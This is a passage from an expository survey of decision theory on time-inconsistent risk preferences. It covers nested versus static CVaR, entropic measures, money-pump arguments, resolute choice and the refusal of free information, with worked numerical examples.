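People with binding limits were 13 percentage points more likely to take the first bet than people who could stop freely. Heimer and colleagues take this as evidence that some people foresee their own reversals and value commitment. This fits poorly with Hey and Lotito's finding that very few subjects are sophisticated, although the two studies measure foresight in different ways.

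Another of their experiments weakens this reading. They told some participants, before the first bet, that they could override their limits. These people were just as willing to start betting as those with binding limits, and 81% of those who reached a limit went on to take more risk. Someone who understood their own inconsistency should have valued the binding limits more. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". Writing down a plan may make people confident enough to start, even if nothing holds them to it.

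They ruled out some other explanations. About 95% of people started betting whether or not they were told that no strategy could raise their expected winnings. It also didn't matter whether people set their limits before or after deciding to start, so the effort of making a plan didn't push them into betting.

A stop-loss order that investors can cancel may therefore encourage them to take a risk they would otherwise have refused, and then fail to limit it. Heimer and colleagues raise the same worry about a European rule that requires investment firms to notify clients when their portfolios fall by 10%, since clients can ignore the warning.

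### What causes the human reversals

A penalty on variance cannot explain this behaviour. A fair bet adds variance without raising the mean, so a mean-variance agent would never have taken the first bet. Such an agent also plans to take more risk after losses and then takes less, whereas the gamblers and traders planned to take less and then took more.

Heimer and colleagues find that cumulative prospect theory fits their results better than the other models they compared, including expected utility and the kind of impatience that economists use to explain broken savings plans. They also tested the theory's central claim, that people start betting because a plan to stop after losses offers a small chance of a large gain. They offered 148 people a choice between a sure sum and two single gambles. One gamble had the spread of results that the plans implied, and the other had the spread that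 actual behaviour produced. About 76% chose to gamble, and 77% of those preferred the spread from the plans.

Other explanations are possible. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey (2024), in *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model*, used salience theory, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that stand out, to predict when people stop gambling. Their experiments supported all of the predictions. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, note that emotions can affect how much risk people take, so past wins and losses could influence choices for reasons unrelated to the objective. Some apparent reversals may be errors in combining probabilities. In the experiment reported in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, the size of the probabilities strongly affected whether people treated a gamble with several stages like its one-stage equivalent.

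Heimer and colleagues also let 160 people see the result of their first bet, then asked for the most they were willing to lose and to gain in total, instead of asking whether they wanted to bet again. The available choices were the same, but the reversal disappeared. People again set a gain limit about three times their loss limit, whether they had just won or lost. A reminder of the overall result may therefore be enough to restore a person's plan. It would not change the choice of the mean-variance agent in the coin tree, which scores the gamble at 1.2 and the dollar at 1 after tails however the question is worded.

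## Replace the objective with one that stays consistent

An agent that binds itself, plans around its later selves or re-optimises keeps its original objective. Others think the objective is the problem. Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, argue that if an agent will not carry out the later steps of a plan, even the first step is a mistake, because the agent chose that step to suit later decisions it will not make. They recommend an objective whose best plan the agent will still want to follow later.

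### Building a measure one period at a time

Write V_t(X) for the value that the agent gives gamble X at date t. The condition for a time-consistent ranking, applied at every date, is

V_t(X) = V_t(V_{t+1}(X))

At date 0, the agent can replace X with V₁(X), a sum it will know at date 1. At date 1, it can replace X with V₂(X), and so on to the end. The agent only has to evaluate one period of uncertainty at a time. Every time-consistent measure is therefore a nested risk measure, which is a chain of one-period measures that the agent applies from the last period backwards.

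Conversely, if the agent picks any one-period measure that respects dominance for each period, such as CVaR, the chain will be time-consistent. Without dominance, a chain can satisfy the recursion and still be time-inconsistent. For example, the mean-variance agent that can take $1 or $20 after tails faces only one toss, so nesting doesn't change its objective. It still plans to take the $1, then takes the $20 once the coin lands tails.

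A time-consistent measure leaves little room for tailoring the later objectives to fit a plan. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that its initial values determine all the later ones if the measure is relevant, meaning that it assigns a negative value to any gamble that might lose money and cannot make any. To find the value of X after tails, consider a contract that pays X − m if the coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. That value is the largest m for which the contract is worth at least zero today.

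### Nested CVaR on the coin tree

The agent that averages the worst 80% of outcomes can instead apply that rule one toss at a time. After tails, it values the dollar at 1 and the gamble at 1.50, as before. Before the first toss, it treats tails as a sure payment of whichever value its plan leads to. Planning to gamble is then an even chance of $1.50 or nothing, which is worth (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.5)/0.8 = 0.5625. Planning to take the dollar is worth (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1)/0.8 = 0.375. The agent therefore plans to gamble and follows that plan after tails.

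The agent's rankings at the two dates now agree because its ranking at the start has changed. Static CVaR, which is computed once from the final result, ranked the dollar higher at the start, by 0.375 to 0.25. The nested agent no longer has this preference, which it would have reversed at the later date.

Like the nested agent, a consistent planner with static CVaR would gamble after tails, but it still evaluates the result with the static CVaR it started with. It values the tree at 25 cents, so it would accept 30 cents to stay out. The nested agent would refuse anything less than 56.25 cents.

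The nested value is higher because nested CVaR lowers the chance of winning by less. CVaR shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones. Static CVaR can take all of that probability from the one outcome that pays $4, which cuts the chance of winning from 0.25 to 0.0625. Nested CVaR has to spread the shift over two tosses. It cuts the chance of a good result on each toss from 0.5 to 0.375, which leaves about a 0.14 chance of winning.

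### Only the entropic family ignores timing

To the nested agent, a one-in-four chance of $4 is worth 56.25 cents if two tosses settle it one after the other, but 25 cents if a single draw does. One might hope for a time-consistent measure that is also law-invariant, so that only the distribution of the final result counts. Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that very few exist. Their theorem, as Beiglböck and colleagues restate it, assumes the following:

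- Better results never lower the value, a sure extra dollar raises it by exactly a dollar, and nothing is worth nothing.
- The measure is relevant and time-consistent.
- Fresh randomness arrives in every period, enough to produce any distribution of results.
- The value at the start depends only on the distribution of the final result.

The measure must then be the entropic one, with the same risk aversion α at every date. The family includes two limits, the mean as α goes to zero and the worst possible result as α grows without bound. It also includes negative values of α, which describe an agent that likes risk.

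It takes one line to check that the entropic measure is consistent. Its value after the news satisfies

e^(−α·V₁(X)) = E[e^(−αX) | news]

Averaging both sides over the possible news gives E[e^(−αX)] on the right, so pricing V₁(X) today gives the same answer as pricing X directly. With α = 0.4, for example, the gamble is worth $1.27 after tails. At the start, an even chance of $1.27 or nothing is worth 55.6 cents, the same as a one-in-four chance of $4 in a single draw.

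The proof that no other objective works has three steps. The first considers a gamble that depends only on a later draw, unrelated to tomorrow's news. The gamble's value tomorrow must be the same whatever the news. If it were worth more after one piece of news than after another equally likely one, holding it only after the first would be worth more today than holding it only after the second, even though the two positions have the same distribution.

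Now suppose the agent gets one of several such gambles, depending on the news. Time consistency allows the agent to replace each gamble with its certainty equivalent. Law invariance means the total does not depend on how the distribution is split into stages. The agent can therefore replace any part of any gamble with its certainty equivalent and leave the total unchanged. This is a form of independence, and a theorem of Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti shows that, apart from the worst-case limit, the measure must then be the certainty equivalent of some expected utility. CVaR violates this independence, since replacing the second toss with its certainty equivalent of $1.50 moves the total from 0.25 to 0.5625.

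The last step uses the condition on sure money. If an extra dollar always adds exactly a dollar to the certainty equivalent, the utility function has to be linear or exponential.

Among the objectives that stay consistent, only the mean and the worst case double in value whenever the gamble doubles. An agent that also wants its attitude to risk not to depend on scale must therefore either ignore risk or consider only the worst possible result.

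An entropic agent must also keep the same α. *Dynamic risk measures* proves that, with enough randomness, the entropic measure is time-consistent only if risk aversion is constant across dates and situations. An agent with α = 1 before the first toss and α = 0.4 after it plans to take the dollar but then gambles. The same happens to an agent whose α falls as it gets richer. Exponential utility, which some authors propose for AI systems, is stable only if its one parameter stays constant.

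### The 2026 extensions

Kupper and Schachermayer worked with infinitely many periods. Beiglböck and colleagues show that two periods are enough for the restriction to hold, and their proof does not assume that the measure is continuous or rewards diversification. The restriction therefore applies whenever news can arrive between the choice and the result.

They also consider a weaker condition, adapted law invariance, which lets the agent care about timing. It requires equal values only for gambles that have the same distribution and reveal information in the same way. Under a mild continuity condition, the relevant time-consistent measures that satisfy it are exactly the nested ones in which each step applies an ordinary law-invariant measure to the next period's value. The measure can differ between steps, so an agent could use the mean in the first period and the average of the worst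 80% of outcomes in the second. A one-in-four chance of $4 would then be worth $1 if a draw in the first period settled it and 25 cents if a draw in the second did.

Nested CVaR is thus a principled choice for someone who accepts that the timing of news matters for its own sake. That is a lot to accept when all the money arrives on the last day and nobody can act on the news. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) find a similar tension for a consumer who spends and invests over time. For a standard form of preferences with no taste for early or late news, they prove that the consumer's plans stay consistent only if the portfolio's certainty-equivalent return in each period does not depend on chance.

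Under regularity conditions, law invariance and time consistency also require the entropic form in continuous time. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for measures defined by backward stochastic differential equations, which carry a value back from the final date as the recursion does in a tree. The paper applies the result to shortfall measures, which give the smallest sum that would bring an agent's expected loss, weighted by a chosen loss function, down to an acceptable level. These measures are time-consistent only if the loss function is linear or exponential.

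More law-invariant measures stay consistent if adding a sure dollar need not raise the value by exactly a dollar. Bensaid and colleagues show that, in their setting, these measures are certainty equivalents of expected utility, with a utility function that may change with the date in a fixed way. With square-root utility, for example, adding a sure $100 to the venture from the first section raises its certainty equivalent by $107.40, from $70.80 to $178.20, because a richer agent is less averse to the same risk. An agent that wants its risk aversion to fall with wealth can therefore have both law invariance and consistency, but its objective is then ordinary expected utility.

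### Rectangular sets of models

A similar condition applies to agents that consider several probability models and assume the worst. Epstein and Schneider called it rectangularity in 2003, and Delbaen studied the equivalent stability condition in 2006. A set of models is rectangular if it consists of every combination of the probabilities allowed at each step.

Iancu and colleagues apply this to their two-move process, where the agent pays 100 if the moves differ. The agent starts with two models, one in which the chance of moving up is 0.4 both times and one in which it is 0.6 both times. The rectangular set contains eight models, because the chance can be 0.4 or 0.6 separately on the first move, after an up move and after a down move. In the worst of these, the second move has a 0.6 chance of differing from the first, whichever way the first went, so the expected cost is 60 from the start.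 At both dates, the agent now prefers to pay the sure 50. But six of the eight models contradict its original belief that the chance is the same both times.

Making a set of models rectangular can only add models, so it can make the agent more cautious but never less. Iancu and colleagues prove that, among coherent measures, a class that includes CVaR, the result is the least cautious time-consistent measure that never values a gamble more highly than the original measure does.

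For CVaR, the enlarged set turns out to give another nested CVaR, with a tail fraction that shrinks over time. In the coin tree, the agent averages the worst 80% at the first toss and the worst 60% at the second:

| Measure | Dollar, before the toss | Gamble, before the toss | Dollar, after tails | Gamble, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, 80% | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Nested CVaR, 80% twice | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
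| Nested CVaR, 80% then 60% | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The agent in the last row takes the dollar at both dates, as the original plan required, but its choices do not always match those under static CVaR. If heads pays $2, the agent values the gamble at 1.17 and the dollar at 1.375, so it prefers the dollar. Under static CVaR, the gamble is worth 1.50 and the dollar 1.375, so the gamble is better. *Dynamic risk measures* reports that no time-consistent measure with the usual convexity and continuity properties has static CVaR as its starting value. Any time-consistent replacement with those properties must therefore give some gamble a different starting value than static CVaR does.

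### How far nested and static risk can part

Nested measures can be too cautious because they take tail averages of tail averages, a concern managers raised with Iancu and colleagues. Suppose an agent averages its losses over the worst 5% of outcomes and faces a $100 loss that happens only if two independent events, each with a 5% chance, both occur. Static CVaR puts the loss at $5. Under nested CVaR, once the first event has happened, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is $100. Before it happens, the agent has a 5% chance of reaching that position, so nested CVaR again puts the loss at $100, as if a loss with a 1 in 400 chance were certain.

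Iancu and colleagues prove that, for gambles that can only lose money, this factor of 20 is the largest possible over two periods at the 5% level. Over three periods, the largest possible factor is 400.

Nesting can also make an agent less cautious. One of their examples can be described as a lottery with four boxes of four tickets, where one draw picks a box and a second picks a ticket from it. Each ticket either wins $35 or loses $1, and the agent averages the worst three quarters of outcomes. In game A, four tickets win, two in each of two boxes. In game B, seven tickets win, four in one box and one in each of the others.

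| Game | Winning tickets | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 16 | −$1 | $3 |
| B | 7 of 16 | $8 | −$1 |

The nested agent would pay up to $3 to play game A but would refuse to play game B even for free, although B offers almost twice the chance of the same prize. In game B it ignores the best ticket in each box and then the best box, which together include every winning ticket. Preferring A does not violate dominance, because some tickets win in A and lose in B. But few people who care about their final wealth would knowingly choose A.

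Nested CVaR also becomes more cautious as news arrives in more steps. Suppose the final result is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10. At the 5% level, static CVaR subtracts about $20.60 from the mean. Nested CVaR subtracts $41.30 if the news arrives in four equal, independent quarterly steps, and $71.50 if the steps are monthly. The total grows because each step's standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the number of steps. The entropic measure subtracts the same amount however often news arrives. Anyone who adopts nested CVaR therefore has to choose the tail fraction and the period length together, because a fraction that suits annual reviews will be far too cautious for monthly ones.

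Iancu and colleagues offer some guidance for choosing the risk measure at each step. Over two periods, nested CVaR with fractions q₁ and q₂ is never more cautious than static CVaR with fraction q if q₁ × q₂ is at least q. For example, an agent that wants to be no more cautious than static CVaR at 5% could use about 22.4% at each step. To guarantee at least as much caution as the static measure, it can apply that measure in the first period and assume the worst case in the second. Reversing the order does not give this guarantee. For more general measures, computing how far the static and nested versions can differ is intractable in the worst case.

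### What a nested objective means to its user

Nested CVaR is harder to explain than static CVaR, which Rudloff and colleagues think is a main reason practitioners avoid it. They interpret it using certainty equivalents. In the last period, the agent works out what sure sum it would accept in place of the final result. One period earlier, that sum is still uncertain, so the agent works out what sure sum it would accept in place of it, and so on back to the start. Shapiro and Pichler interpret a nested measure of costs as a series of insurance premiums, with the agent buying cover at each date for the period ahead. Both interpretations describe the calculation correctly, but they don't explain why someone who never buys or sells along the way should care about the intermediate prices.

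Rudloff and colleagues test their recommendation on an investor with two periods. Cash earns nothing, and a stock doubles or halves with equal chances in each period. The investor gives equal weight to the mean and to the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. With $100 to start, the results are as follows, where the score applies the original objective to final wealth:

| Policy | Stock at the start | Stock after a rise | Mean | Worst 5% | Score |
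|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $50 | $150 | $131.25 | $75 | 103.13 |
| Re-optimise | $50 | $0 | $112.50 | $75 | 93.75 |
| Nested objective | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 | 100.00 |

All three hold no stock after a fall. The original plan puts everything into stock after a rise, because even if the stock then halves, the investor ends up with $75, no less than after an early fall. Holding stock after a rise therefore doesn't change the worst 5% of outcomes, so only the mean matters there. Rudloff and colleagues see this as a defect, since a risk-averse investor plans to act as if risk did not matter. When the rise comes, the investor recalculates and sells all the stock.

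The re-optimiser's score is 9.09% below the plan's. Rudloff and colleagues computed this gap for horizons of up to ten periods and for different weights on the tail. The gap is always zero for an investor who cares only about the mean or only about the tail. At ten periods, it is under 0.1% with a weight of 0.3 on the tail, 28% with equal weights, and 68% with a weight of 0.8 on the tail.

These figures are good evidence against re-optimising but weaker evidence for the nested objective, because an investor who could commit to the original plan would also beat the nested investor, by 103.13 to 100. A consistent planner would do the same as the nested investor here, since it foresees selling after a rise and so never buys. The nested investor refuses to buy any amount of a stock with an expected return of 25% per period, which may be more cautious than the original objective was meant to be.

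### Compromises between static and nested measures

Some researchers look for conditions weaker than full consistency. Roorda and Schumacher (2015) characterise two of them and describe valuations that satisfy them while keeping chosen properties at each step. Static CVaR fails even the mild requirement that a gamble acceptable in every situation tomorrow be acceptable today. Suppose a fair coin pays nothing on heads, and tails leads to a second fair toss that wins $5 or loses $3. The agent that averages the worst 80% values the gamble at zero after either result of the first toss, but at −0.625 before it.

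Another approach keeps static CVaR at the start and lets the tail fraction vary with the news. *A Global Time-Consistent CVaR Hedging Strategy*, by Jalili and Gaillardetz, applies this approach to hedging options. It relies on a theorem of Pflug and Pichler that static CVaR equals a weighted average of the CVaRs on the separate branches, using the weights that minimize that average. A branch with more weight gets a larger tail fraction. For the gamble in the coin tree, the fraction after tails is 60%, which gives back the original 0.25.

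This fraction depends on the whole gamble, unlike the fractions in a fixed nested measure. If heads paid $5 instead of nothing, the outcomes that static CVaR ignores would all lie on the heads branch, and the fraction after tails would be 100%. The agent therefore has to remember what it would have won on heads to know how cautious to be after tails.

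## Whether a rational agent may have such preferences at all

Many decision theorists think that no rational agent would have an objective that violates independence, and that an agent that reverses its plans should change its preferences and maximise expected utility. Others think that some of these objectives are reasonable and that an agent can keep them. The two sides often argue about the common ratio effect.

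### The common-ratio tree

In the two-stage version described earlier, an agent has a 0.25 probability of getting through the first stage, after which it chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the first stage, an agent with the usual preferences plans to gamble, because it prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Once it gets through, it takes the sure $3,000 instead. In the coin tree, the agent switched the other way, from a safe plan to a risky choice.

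The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which she set out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, can produce both preferences. List the possible results from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The value of a gamble is then

REU = u(x₁) + r(P(X ≥ x₂))·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(X ≥ xₙ))·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent counts the worst result in full, then adds each successive improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this gives expected utility. If r(p) is below p, improvements count for less, so the worst results count for more. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak treats r as a third attitude, alongside utility and belief, that measures how much weight an agent gives to the worse possibilities.

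Suppose that utility equals money and r(p) = (p + p²)/2. The venture from the first section pays at least $50 with probability 0.9 and $100 with probability 0.7, so it is worth 0.855 × 50 + 0.595 × 50 = $72.50 to this agent, compared with a mean of $80. In the common-ratio tree, the agent's values are:

| | Take the $3,000 | Gamble for $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 468.75 | 480 |
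| After getting through | 3,000 | 2,880 |

Gambling raises the prize by a third, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the weight on winning by less than a quarter. Before the first stage, gambling lowers the weight by 23%, from r(0.25) to r(0.2), so the agent prefers to gamble. After the first stage, gambling means giving up a certain prize, which lowers the weight by 28%, from r(1) to r(0.8), so the agent prefers not to gamble.

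CVaR also fits the formula if r may be flat over part of its range. For CVaR over the worst 80% of outcomes, r is zero up to p = 0.2 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The debate about Buchak's theory therefore also covers CVaR. Mean-variance doesn't fit, because it can rank a gamble below one that never pays more, and the formula can't do that.

### Hammond's argument

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, argued that rational behaviour in decision trees requires independence. The argument needs three premises:

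- What an agent should choose at any point depends only on the results it can still reach from there.
- The agent carries out its plans.
- If two trees offer the same gambles, the agent must end up with the same gamble in both, however the trees arrange the steps.

Under these assumptions, someone who prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 will take the $3,000 if they get through the first stage, because only what is still reachable matters. Since they carry out their plans, they must have planned to take it. And since the arrangement of the steps makes no difference, they must also choose a 25% chance of $3,000 over a 20% chance of $4,000 when a single draw settles everything. Independence requires this, and the same reasoning works for any gambles and probabilities.

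Anyone who wants to keep the common-ratio preferences must give up a premise. A naive agent fails to carry out its plans, while a consistent planner carries them out but ends up with different gambles depending on how the steps are arranged. It gets the 20% chance of $4,000 in a single draw and the 25% chance of $3,000 in the two-stage tree. An agent with a nested measure also treats the two trees differently, because it cares about when it receives information. McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, quotes Hammond's demand that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" and disputes the argument.

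Hammond's paper opens, in a passage that the philosopher Isaac Levi quotes, with the "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that people value acts by their consequences, and Hammond presented his premises as part of this view. But someone can accept the hypothesis and still hold that the consequences of a choice include more than what lies ahead. In 2022 Hammond restated the argument in terms of avoiding consequences that an agent could predict it would regret. He proved that preferences pass this test only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence.

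### Risks already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects the premise that only reachable results matter. On his view, a risk that an agent has already run is like a meal already eaten: it is gone, but it still affects what the agent wants next. His best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Once the coin has favoured her son, she doesn't want to toss it again, even though she preferred a toss before, because her daughter has already had her chance.

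Dekel and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, explain how Machina's agent forms its later preferences. It takes its original preferences and conditions them on the risk it has borne. In the coin tree, this means that after tails it still scores each option as part of the whole gamble:

score of Y after tails = V₀(nothing with probability 1/2, Y with probability 1/2)

After tails, the mean-variance agent still scores the dollar at 0.45 and the gamble at 0.40, so it takes the dollar as planned. The scores of 1 and 1.2 that led to the reversal came from dropping the heads branch. Remembering the risk works for the other objectives too. In the common-ratio tree, the agent still compares 480 with 468.75 after it gets through, so it gambles.

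This rule prevents reversals because the later ranking is the earlier one with the lost branches held fixed. But it would do the same for any objective, however odd. For example, the mean-variance agent that can take $1 or $20 after tails would remember the heads branch and turn down the $20. An agent therefore needs a reason to remember the lost branch other than avoiding reversals.

The mother has such a reason, because she cares about fairness. But an expected-utility theorist can account for her preference by describing the results more fully. "My son gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different result from "my son gets the treat because I chose him", and once she distinguishes them she no longer violates independence. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* applies the same approach to people who care about what others would have done in situations that never arose. If consequences include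 these unrealised actions, such people do value acts by their consequences.

This move needs a limit, because any preferences could be made to look rational by describing the results finely enough. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) proposes treating two results as the same whenever a rational agent would have to be indifferent between them. This does not settle the original disagreement. An investor who cares only about final wealth has no obvious reason to value a dollar differently because a coin might have landed heads, so Machina's reply is weaker for the investor than for the mother.

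### Resolute choice and the later self

McClennen rejects the same premise by a different route. His resolute agent takes the dollar after tails because that was its plan.

A resolute agent has a clear advantage over a consistent planner. It can turn down the 42 cents that the planner would accept to stay out of the coin tree, so it gets the full benefit of commitment without paying for it.

The usual objection is that the later self has no reason to keep to the plan, because after tails the agent prefers the gamble. A defender of resolve may answer that keeping to the plan leaves the agent better off than if it had been unable to plan, since it would then have taken the 42 cents. Gustafsson replies that this comparison no longer applies after tails, because the 42 cents is not on offer by then. The agent's choice is between the dollar and the gamble, and it prefers the gamble.

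Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolve in the literature and rejects all of them as ways to save preferences like these. Applied to the coin tree, they work as follows:

| Account | What happens after tails | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | The agent takes the dollar although it prefers the gamble | Its preferences cover everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational |
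| Revision | It now prefers the dollar, because adopting the plan changed its preferences | If it had to change its preferences to avoid trouble, the old ones were at fault |
| Constraint | It can no longer gamble | People who adopt a plan are still able to break it |
| Second-order | It prefers the gamble but also wants to be steadfast | A wish to be steadfast belongs among its ordinary preferences |
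| Fine-grained | It prefers a dollar with the plan kept to a gamble with the plan broken | Having once adopted a plan is no reason to value keeping it |
| Conservative | It gambles, because it keeps to plans only when it doesn't prefer to break them | This is no help when it strictly prefers to break the plan |

The objections to revision and constraint are strong. An agent that rewrites its preferences, or makes itself unable to gamble, is using a binding device. Gustafsson points out that such a device is an extra option, which someone setting up the problem could leave out or make too expensive.

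The objection to the counter-preferential account is less decisive. It assumes that a rational agent acts on its preference among the options still open to it. The resolute agent rejects this assumption and holds that a choice can be right because it is part of the best plan. Neither side can prove its starting point to the other. Hey and Lotito's experiment suggests that many people do keep to plans in this way, but they could still be irrational to do so.

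### Paying for what one already has

Critics of these preferences want an argument that doesn't begin with a principle about plans. One candidate is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain. The standard pump for the common-ratio preferences works on a naive agent. The agent starts with a 25% chance of $3,000 and pays $5 to exchange it for a 20% chance of $4,000. If it gets through the first stage, it now has an 80% chance of $4,000, and it pays another $50 to exchange that for a sure $3,000. Overall, it has paid at least $5 to end up with the gamble it started with.

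An agent with foresight won't pay the $5, because it can see that it will trade back. Gustafsson therefore builds a money pump that works on agents with foresight. With this section's numbers, the agent starts with the 20% chance of $4,000, in two stages. A dealer offers to leave the agent alone if it pays $5 now. If the agent refuses and gets through the first stage, the dealer will offer $3,000 in exchange for what is now an 80% chance of $4,000.

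The agent knows that it would accept the $3,000. If it refuses to pay, it therefore has a 25% chance of $3,000, worth 468.75. If it pays, it keeps its gamble and loses $5 in every case, which is worth 475. So it pays. But it could have kept the same gamble for nothing by refusing both offers. The result depends on how the agent makes decisions over time:

| Agent | Pays the $5? | After getting through | Ends up with | Value at the start |
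|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Takes the $3,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | 468.75 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Gets no offer | 20% chance of $4,000, minus $5 | 475 |
| Resolute | No | Refuses the $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | 480 |

The naive agent escapes this pump but does worse than the sophisticated one. Only resolve, or a memory like that of Machina's agent, protects against both pumps. The $5 is the same sort of payment as the five cents that the mean-variance agent would pay before the first toss to commit itself to the dollar. A precommitter would consider that a sensible price for binding its later choices, but Gustafsson's point is that an agent with better preferences wouldn't need to bind them.

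His argument depends on several assumptions. The agent knows all the dealer's offers in advance, so the dealer doesn't profit from superior knowledge. It predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. It judges each choice only by the outcomes it can still reach. If it prefers one thing to another, it would pay some small sum to get the one it prefers. And a rational agent never pays for something it knows it could keep for free by turning down every offer.

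Working backwards is controversial in some problems, because the agent may have to trust its later self to be rational even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson's pump avoids this difficulty because the argument doesn't rely on what the agent would do after such a choice. Suppose that refusing to pay the $5 were rational. The agent could then trust itself to choose rationally after getting through, and it would take the $3,000. But that makes refusing worse than paying, so refusing can't have been rational.

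Gustafsson accepts that paying $5 is the best the agent can do. He criticizes the preferences, which put the agent in a position where its best choice is to pay for what it already has. He also assumes that preferences are irrational everywhere if some possible situation would force an agent who has them to act irrationally. An investor who will never meet such a dealer could reject that assumption. The investor would lose no money to the pump, but would still face the reversals that make it possible.

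The money pump works against preferences that reverse outright, as in both trees. In milder violations, an agent strictly prefers A to B but becomes indifferent once each is part of a larger gamble. Gustafsson argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that defending different versions of independence requires different assumptions. In the later book, the argument against these milder violations also requires that preferences be complete and transitive, and that the agent always prefer a gamble to a slightly worse copy of it.

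### Turning down free information

In *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, Wakker (1988) found another consequence of violating independence. Suppose the agent must choose now between the 25% chance of $3,000 and the 20% chance of $4,000. Before it chooses, someone offers to tell it for free whether it has got through the first stage.

If the news is bad, the choice makes no difference, and if it is good, the agent will take the sure $3,000. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing the 25% chance of $3,000, worth 468.75. An agent that turns the information down can choose the 20% chance of $4,000, worth 480, so it would pay up to $11.25 to avoid finding out. Similarly, the mean-variance agent would pay up to five cents not to see the first coin before choosing between the dollar and the gamble. Ignorance is a commitment device because an agent that doesn't know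 how the coin landed still judges the whole gamble.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it. Wakker shows that every violation of independence leads an agent to refuse free information in some problem. An agent that never refuses free information must therefore satisfy independence, provided it can compare all gambles and its preferences are transitive.

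In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) apply this to Buchak's theory, using smaller versions of Allais's lotteries and r(p) = p², her usual example. An agent holds one of 100 tickets. The safe lottery pays $1,000 on every ticket. The risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. The agent values the safe lottery at $1,000 and the risky one at $990.10, so it prefers the safe one. If it learned that its ticket was among the first eleven, it would value the risky lottery at about $1,653 and switch. If it learned that its ticket was among the other 89, both lotteries would pay $1,000. Finding out would therefore leave it with the risky lottery's payoff whichever ticket it held. It values that prospect at $9.90 less than the safe lottery, so it would pay up to $9.90 not to find out.

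Buchak explains such refusals by the risk that true information will mislead. In the common-ratio tree, an agent that accepts the news chooses the $3,000 over the gamble. With probability 0.2, the gamble would have won, and the agent ends up $1,000 poorer than if it had refused the news. With probability 0.05, the gamble would have lost, and the agent ends up $3,000 richer. The chance of a better decision always makes up for the chance of a worse one if the agent maximises expected utility, but it may not if the agent puts extra weight on bad results.

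She also suggested that such an agent might still have a duty to look, in order to form accurate beliefs, even when looking doesn't serve its other goals. Campbell-Moore and Salow disagree. They argue that if caution is rational in pursuing money, it should also be rational in pursuing accuracy, and they show that such an agent can sometimes do better, by its own measure of accuracy, if it avoids the evidence.

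Schlee (1991), in *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory*, proves that complete information never harms an agent whose preferences satisfy a weak form of dominance. If the agent in the common-ratio tree could learn the results of both stages before choosing, it would take the $4,000 whenever the gamble was going to win and the $3,000 whenever only the sure payment was available. Choosing this way is worth about $589, well above $480. The agent therefore accepts complete information and refuses only partial information.

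Mean-variance preferences lack even this protection. Suppose the earlier agent, which can have either $1 or $20 if a coin lands tails, may choose between them before or after looking at the coin. The coin is the only uncertainty, so looking gives the agent complete information. If it looked and saw tails, it would take the $20. But before the coin is seen, the plan to take $20 on tails scores −10, so the agent prefers to choose the $1 without looking.

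Wakker's argument assumes that the agent can't settle its later choice in advance. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that a resolute agent can accept the news and gamble anyway, so it has no reason to refuse the news. Wakker also assumes that the news changes only the agent's probabilities. People may avoid a medical test because they dread the result, but he would count the dread as part of the outcome. He admits that this can look circular, since a defender of independence could always say that some condition like this had failed. He suggests reading his paper partly as a proposal about how to set up decision theory.

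Refusing free information is not always a sign of faulty preferences. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that even an agent that maximises expected utility may have to refuse free, relevant information if it is unsure how it will revise its beliefs. The agent in the common-ratio tree has no such doubt about its later reasoning, but refuses because it expects its later self to want something else.

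### One agent or many selves

Buchak defends the preferences by asking which options count as available to an agent. The philosopher Rachael Briggs had raised an objection using a version of the information problem in which the agent receives a small bonus for accepting the news. Suppose the bonus in the common-ratio tree is $5. A sophisticated agent that accepts will take the $3,000 after good news, so accepting is worth 468.75 + 5 = 473.75. It therefore refuses and keeps the original gamble, worth 480. But if it had accepted the news and gambled anyway, it would have had the same gamble with an extra $5 in every case, worth 485. Briggs argues that the agent has chosen a dominated strategy, since it could have taken each step leading to the 485.

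Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose something worse than an available option, but she denies that the better option is available to a sophisticated agent, because at no single time can the agent choose the whole strategy. At the start it can accept the bonus, but it can't make its later self gamble. Later it can gamble, but it prefers not to.

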